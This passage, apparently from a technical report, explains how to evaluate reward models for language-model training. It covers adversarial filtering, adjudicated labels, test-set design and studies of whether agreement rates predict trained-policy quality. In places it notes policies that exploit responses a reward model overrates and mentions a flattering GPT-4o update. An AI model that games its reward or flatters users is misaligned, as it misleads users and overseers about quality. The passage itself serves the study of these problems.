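The developer therefore needs adjudicated labels for the disagreements, but adjudicators also make mistakes. If one adjudicator is wrong 5% of the time, independently of everyone else, they will correctly identify about 428 of the reward model's errors and wrongly add about 48 pairs on which it was right, so about one in ten of the resulting test pairs would have a wrong label. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which two such adjudicators both judge the reward model wrong, the test set will contain about 406 real errors and only two or three mislabeled pairs. A third adjudicator can decide the pairs on which the first two disagree.

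Even a developer who judged every disagreement correctly would miss the 50 pairs on which the reward model and the label are both wrong. That number can be much larger if the two tend to err on the same pairs. Suppose the error rates are the same, but the reward model and the labels are both wrong on 300 pairs. Their errors then correlate at 0.38, close to the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured between people and a language model. There would be only 900 disagreements, containing 200 of the reward model's 500 errors. Seeing fewer disagreements, the developer might conclude that the model was better, while missing 60% of its errors.

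### The debate over adversarial filtering

Researchers who test language understanding have argued about adversarial selection for years. In adversarial filtering, they generate many candidate questions and keep those that an existing model, called the adversary, gets wrong. Supporters wanted harder tests because models were reaching top scores on standard ones, sometimes by exploiting accidental patterns like those in RewardBench's answer formats.

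Bowman and Dahl accept that standard tests had these problems but argue that adversarial filtering doesn't fix them. A new model can beat the adversary by making different errors instead of fewer, because the questions that would expose its errors may not be in the test. The filter can also remove every question about a skill the adversary has mastered, so the test wouldn't reveal if a new model lacked that skill.

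Selecting test pairs that one reward model gets wrong favours models that make different errors. Suppose three reward models are each right on 80% of 1,000 pairs, and a developer keeps the 200 pairs that model A gets wrong, so A scores 0%. Model B's errors are independent of A's, so it scores 80% on these pairs. Model C comes from the same family as A and shares half of its errors, so it scores 50%. The test makes B look far better than the others, although all three are equally accurate on the full set.

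In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects with 18 language models. For each of four tests, they took each model in turn as the adversary, trained simple classifiers on its internal representations, and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They then ranked all 18 models on the questions that remained.

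Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder questions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. But the models' ranking depended on which model was the adversary. A model almost always dropped several places when the adversary had the same base model, except for the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

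The filter also selected questions with doubtful labels. On the two tests with individual human labels, annotators agreed less about the questions it kept, and less still when the adversary was stronger. Some may be hard, some ambiguous and some mislabelled. The disagreement example above has the same problem, because a wrong label looks the same as an error by a good model.

Phang and colleagues don't reject the method. They note that the filtered questions were harder for almost every model, and they expect some instability when all the models have similar scores. On the two tests of common sense, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering. Ambiguous questions can also be valuable if researchers score models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. Other defenders cite the benefits for training. Phang and colleagues report a 2020 finding by Le Bras and colleagues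 that models trained on filtered data did better on data from other sources. That is a good reason to train on filtered data, but it doesn't show that a filtered test ranks models fairly.

The objections are strongest when a filtered test is used to rank models publicly. They matter less to a developer testing one reward model before training a policy on it, who has little reason to care that the test is unfair to this model compared with others. Searching for the model's errors also resembles how the developer will use it, because training and best-of-n sampling favour responses that the model overrates. The objection about missing skills still applies, so the developer needs ordinary pairs as well. Bowman and Dahl suggest combining a conventional test with occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid questions that each system gets wrong.

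Selection can also make a test too easy. A developer who tries to remove bad labels by keeping only pairs on which several AI judges agree will also remove many hard pairs. This raises the reward model's score, just as dropping pairs that divide annotators does. If the judges' verdict also becomes the label, any mistake they share with the reward model will count as a success. When the judges disagree on a pair, sending it to human adjudicators is safer than dropping it.

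### A recipe for building the set

The developer should take pairs from several sources, because each finds different faults:

| Source | What it finds | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polished answers that miss the instruction | Preference for good writing over following instructions | May not resemble real responses |
| Right and wrong answers in several styles | How much style affects the verdict | Covers only the chosen styles |
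| Edits that keep the meaning | Reliance on accidental patterns | Some edits may change the meaning |
| Votes in which the plainer answer won | Preference for length or formatting in real use | Collects voting mistakes |
| Top-scoring responses that judges reject | Faults that optimisation would exploit | Specific to one reward model and policy |

For every group of conflict pairs, the developer should add a similar group in which the better-looking response is also the better one. Otherwise a reward model that always prefers plain answers will score very well. The developer should record the source of each pair and report a separate score for each source, since a combined score would depend on how many pairs came from each.

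At least two adjudicators should then judge each pair independently, without seeing the reward model's scores, the original label or the source of the pair. They should see the responses in random order. People who wrote or picked the pairs shouldn't adjudicate them, because they know the intended answer. Zeng and colleagues excluded such people from the agreement check on LLMBar for this reason. Adjudicators also need the option to say that neither response is better, because forcing a choice would add arbitrary labels. The developer should count these ties separately.

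Adjudicators who know that every pair is a suspected error may start looking for reasons to decide against the reward model. To prevent this, the developer can mix in randomly chosen pairs on which the model and the label agree. As described earlier, these pairs also help measure the errors that the model and the labels share.

The number of pairs needed depends on how precise the score must be. For a score of about 45%, the 95% margin of error is 10 points with 100 pairs, 5 points with 400 and 3 points with 1,000. If conflict pairs make up 10% of real use, a 5-point error in their score changes the estimate of overall accuracy by only half a point, so 400 pairs are usually enough for the reweighting formula. Detecting small improvements takes many more pairs. Bowman and Dahl say a test typically needs a few thousand questions to detect a rise from 80% to 81%.

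Two versions of a reward model are easier to compare when both are tested on the same pairs. Suppose the new version fixes 50 of the old version's errors on 400 pairs and makes 30 new ones. Its accuracy is 5 points higher, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points.

These margins assume that the pairs are independent. RM-Bench's chat section has 387 hard comparisons, three for each of 129 prompts. The margin of error would be about 5 points if all the comparisons were independent, and about 9 points if the three for each prompt always came out the same way. A developer with many versions of each pair should therefore count prompts and calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts.

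Finally, the developer should reserve part of the test set, perhaps half of the prompts, before looking at any results. Nobody should use that part to train the reward model, adjust a bias correction or decide which new pairs to write. It should include at least one source of pairs that is missing from the part used for tuning, to test whether improvements carry over to new kinds of pairs. Wu and colleagues found such an effect when they trained their reward model only on paraphrases and it also became more robust to other kinds of edit.

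If the reserved part contains errors that the developer found in the current reward model, that model scores 0% on those pairs. Some of the errors were near-ties that could go the other way after retraining, so almost any new version will look better. To measure how much of the improvement comes from chance, the developer can compare the new version with a copy of the current model retrained on the original data with a different random seed. If that copy scores 25% on the reserved errors and the corrected reward model scores 60%, the correction accounts for about 35 points. Once the developer uses these results to choose between versions, the reserved pairs become tuning data, and testing the next version requires new ones.

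## Comparing the agreement rate with the trained model's behaviour

Ordinary and adversarial test sets both score a reward model on existing responses. Developers want to know what kind of policy the reward model will produce, and the direct way to find out is to train a policy with it. Several research groups have trained policies with many different reward models and checked whether higher agreement rates led to better policies.

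### Where agreement predicts the result

Frick and colleagues ran the experiment closest to real use. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and another response, at a randomly selected rank, became the "rejected" one. They then trained the policy on this fixed set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the chosen responses more likely.

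The team put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with the original policy and two other unmodified models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Reward model | Agreement with earlier Arena votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
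| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| None (original policy) | | 1178 |

The two reward models with the highest agreement rates produced the two best policies. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measures and the policies' scores, and agreement on individual pairs was the best predictor they found. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they scored each reward model mainly on the categories of prompt where it was weaker. The overall agreement rates in the table give a correlation of 0.71.

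Other measures were much worse at predicting how good the trained policy would be. How well a reward model ranked 20 chat models had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained with it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B nearly reproduced the voters' ranking of those models, but the policy trained with it was no better than the original model. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies.

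The table also shows that agreement rate and policy score are only loosely related. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error of about 10 points. OffsetBias and Nemotron had nearly the same agreement rate, but their policies finished 28 points apart. The full range of scores is also modest. The best policy led the original by 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two.

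Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n on a much larger sample. They had one policy write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, then used each of 113 reward models to select one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected. Most of RewardBench 2's labels come from checks of correctness, so this result is stronger evidence that accuracy on checked labels predicts best-of-n performance than that agreement with annotators does. They used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got more of the 16 responses right, which left fewer wrong responses for the reward models to rule out.

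There is a simple reason to expect accuracy to matter for best-of-n. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a reward model whose score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both following normal distributions. Under those assumptions, if the model ranks a share p of random pairs correctly, the share of the possible best-of-n gain that it captures is:

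Share of gain = sin(π(p − ½))

An accuracy of 65% captures 45% of the gain, 75% captures 71%, and 85% captures 89%, for any n. Real errors often depend on the response, and the true score can then fall as selection becomes stronger, as in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier. Wen and colleagues found that, as selection became stronger, the true score hardly fell when one reward model was the standard of truth, but fell under nearly every imperfect model when another was.

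### Reinforcement learning levels off

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models came from the same lineage as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring of these nine reward models produced a policy that averaged 60.2, compared with 59.8 for the highest-scoring.

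Three other reward models were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and performed best in best-of-16 selection, but their policies scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The difference in lineage is small, since Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training. Two reward models from the Tulu 3 lineage were trained on different prompts, and their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. The team deliberately made the remaining three reward models bad by training them on flipped labels.

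Malik and colleagues list each reward model's agreement with Chatbot Arena votes as well. Their figures give these correlations between that agreement rate and the results:

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 17 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Without the three trained on flipped labels | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| Only the nine that matched the policy | 0.90 | 0.12 |

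The 0.89 for reinforcement learning depends almost entirely on the three bad reward models. Two of them agreed with only 51% and 36% of the votes, low enough to identify them as bad, but the third agreed with 62%, about as often as the normal ones. Among the other 14, a higher agreement rate didn't predict a better policy. The policies from the nine matched models differed by at most 1.2 points, which could be chance variation between runs, so there was little to predict among them.

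The lineage effect held when the team weakened the penalty for drifting from the original policy, but the evidence for it comes from only three reward models and one starting policy. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to a model from one's own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished reward model. In a more extreme case, Lai and colleagues trained policies with two reward models that had nearly equal agreement rates, and one policy improved while the other collapsed.

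### Different policies at the same accuracy

Wen and colleagues avoided annotator error by treating a reward model as the ground truth. They trained ten reward models from the same starting model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs.

For each combination, they measured the imperfect model's accuracy on RewardBench responses and optimised a policy with it. They then divided the policy's gain in true score by the gain from optimising directly for the true score. If optimising for the true score gains 2 points and optimising with the imperfect model gains 1.5, the result is 0.75.

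Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this result for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. The team also ranked the policy from the most accurate reward model among the nine and averaged 1 divided by its rank. This average would be 1 if the most accurate model always gave the best policy, 0.5 if it always gave the second best, and about 0.31 if accuracy were unrelated to rank. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for reinforcement learning.

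These figures don't measure how well agreement with people predicts anything, because no person judged the responses. Random label flips are also a simpler fault than a learned bias towards length or flattery. The reinforcement learning had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so over-optimisation may have been worse than in ordinary training.

The correlation depended on which responses were paired in the test. For best-of-n, the most useful pairs matched a middling response with a poor one, while for reinforcement learning they matched a top response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushes the policy further, so the ranking of very good responses matters more. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under reinforcement learning.

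Taking the test responses from the policy did not consistently raise the correlation. This is some evidence against the advice to label the policy's own outputs, but the responses came from the policy before training, so they could not show faults that appear only during training. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, to as much as 0.68 for best-of-n and 0.69 for reinforcement learning.

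### Why the gaps between scores matter

Accuracy counts a mistake between two nearly equal responses the same as a mistake between an excellent response and a dangerous one. It also ignores how far apart the scores are. Ignoring the gaps is harmless in best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so the gaps between them affect how quickly the policy learns.

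Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%. Two reward models score them on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Response 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Response 3 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Response 4 | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
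| Variance of the scores | | 0.0005 | 0.0725 |

In a simple version of reinforcement learning, training pushes each response up or down by its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. Response 1 gets a push of 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 with model A and 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.11 with model B. Training with model B also pushes response 2 down too hard, but the push towards response 1 outweighs that mistake. At the start of training, average quality rises almost nine times as fast with model B as with the perfectly accurate model A.

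Multiplying all of model A's scores by a large number would fix this, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The problem remains if most of a reward model's score range is taken up by responses that the policy almost never writes. Training with the same reward model can therefore be fast for one policy and slow for another, which may partly explain Malik and colleagues' lineage effect.

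Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore increases this minimum time tenfold. For a simplified policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

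Razin and colleagues tested this by training a small language model with each of six reward models, treating the scores of the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. One of the six, an artificial model, ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were close together. It improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores, at −0.51 with accuracy on an existing dataset, and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, and the researchers point out that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain.

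High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. The advantage of a high-variance reward model can also be temporary. In long runs, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did in training on the true reward itself, and sometimes fell.

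### Harmless and helpful errors

Some ranking errors don't slow training. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on reinforcement learning. An error is usually harmless if the wrongly scored response still scores below the policy's current average, because training won't make that response more common. If the average is 0.2, for example, swapping the scores of two bad responses at −0.5 and −0.9 hardly matters, though the swap would still count as a mistake in an accuracy figure.

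An error can even help. In one of the paper's examples, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. Suppose the policy gives the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones 79% of the time. The average reward is then −0.62. By the same rule as before, the mediocre response gets a push of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.28, and the best response only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The policy first learns to give the mediocre response nearly every time, and can then keep doing so for a very long time.

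Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.98, and only the best response gets a positive push, of 0.02. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can reach the best response much sooner with this error. But the reward model now gives mediocre and bad responses the same score. If we drew random pairs of responses of different quality from the starting policy, it would score the better one higher only 6% of the time, counting ties as failures.

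By the same reasoning, a less obvious error can also be harmful. If the reward model gives a bad response a middling score, the policy can get stuck on that response even when the best response still scores higher.

Shang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for following one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success led it to learn both. But in other cases half credit worked and the stricter reward failed, so developers can't assume that withholding partial credit is safe.

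They then adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are probably harmless, and tested it with 13 reward models and four starting policies. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but every version's correlation with that gain was below 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The main experiments again used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, and ArmoRM agreed with only 60.6% of the human votes in Frick and colleagues' data. The results therefore show how well accuracy predicts gains in ArmoRM's scores, which may differ considerably from what people want.

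### When the same people judge the test and the result

Frick and colleagues avoided that problem by having people judge the trained policies. But the votes used to test the reward models came from the same website as the votes used to rank the policies. If those voters share a bias, a reward model with the same bias will have a higher agreement rate and will also train a policy they prefer. The agreement rate would then correlate with the policies' rankings, which would look like confirmation even if the policies had become worse.

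Suppose 30% of test pairs are conflict pairs, and voters pick the better-looking response in 70% of them. In the other pairs, the better response also looks better, and voters pick it 90% of the time. One reward model always picks the better response and another always picks the better-looking one:

| | Rewards quality | Rewards looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with voters | 72% | 84% |
| Votes won by its policy against the other policy | 42% | 58% |
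| Prompts on which only its policy is correct | 40% | 0% |

The last two rows assume that on 40% of prompts, one policy gives a plain correct answer and the other gives an attractive wrong one. On the rest, the policies do equally well and split the votes. Both the agreement rate and the votes favour the worse policy, and more votes would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

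Frick and colleagues' data allow a partial check. When they used style control to remove the effect of length and formatting from the policies' Arena scores, the correlations with agreement fell slightly. Based on their published scores, the correlation for the overall agreement rate fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and the correlation for accuracy on pairs with checked answers fell from 0.60 to 0.58. The best policy's lead over the original fell from 38 points to 32.

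So, based on only nine policies, a shared preference for length and formatting appears to explain only a small part of the result. But style control doesn't adjust for flattery, a confident tone or errors that voters miss, and any of these could still raise both figures.

Written criteria can create the same problem. The test pairs in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) come from a language model that wrote one response to satisfy a particular user's criteria and another to avoid them. The benchmark uses the same criteria to judge the trained policies. Ma and colleagues report that its scores predict those policies' results better than earlier personalized benchmarks do. That prediction is useful if the criteria capture what the user wants, and people did check the criteria. But if a criterion is wrong, a reward model that follows it will score higher on the test, and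 the policy trained with that reward model will also be judged better.

To avoid this, a developer has to judge the trained policy with a source that doesn't share the test's likely errors. The simplest examples are mathematics problems with known answers and programs with thorough hidden tests. For open-ended answers, better-placed judges can compare the policies, as they would to produce adjudicated labels. A developer can also count particular faults, such as invented quotations or agreement with a user's false belief, before and after training.

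Most of Malik and colleagues' outcome tests have checkable answers, so voters' taste for style can't explain their best-of-16 result. But these tests can also miss faults, because a policy can answer more mathematics problems correctly while becoming more flattering in conversation. RewardBench 2 uses mostly new prompts, which also reduces the risk that it predicts the outcome tests because it reuses their prompts.

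### How few reward models the studies cover

Most of these studies include few reward models, even when they have many votes or prompts. Frick and colleagues' 12,190 votes measure nine policies precisely, but the sample size for testing whether agreement predicts results is nine. The intervals below are too narrow because they treat the reward models as independent, although many share a base model or training data.

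| Study and method | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.93 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO, without flipped labels | 14 | −0.29 | −0.71 to 0.28 |
| Shang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 13 per policy | Below 0.4 | −0.19 to 0.78 for a value of 0.4 |

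Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so their figures are also less certain than 90 independent results would be. Frick and colleagues compared dozens of measures on only nine policies, so the best measure will have come out on top partly by luck.

For best-of-n, most of the evidence supports using accuracy to choose a reward model, at least when n is moderate and the labels are mostly right. Malik and colleagues' large sample, Wen and colleagues' experiment and the theory all support this. So do the human votes in Malik and colleagues' data, with a correlation of 0.88 even when the bad reward models are excluded.

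For reinforcement learning, the studies support rejecting a reward model when its agreement rate is very low, but not choosing between two decent ones by a few points of agreement. Frick and colleagues' result is more encouraging, but their experiment used DPO to train each policy on responses from the original policy, so it didn't test how the reward models would score new kinds of response that emerge during training.

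A clearer answer would require more training runs. Measuring a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.2 either way would take around 50 reward models, each used to train the same starting policy. That is about three times as many as Malik and colleagues used for reinforcement learning.
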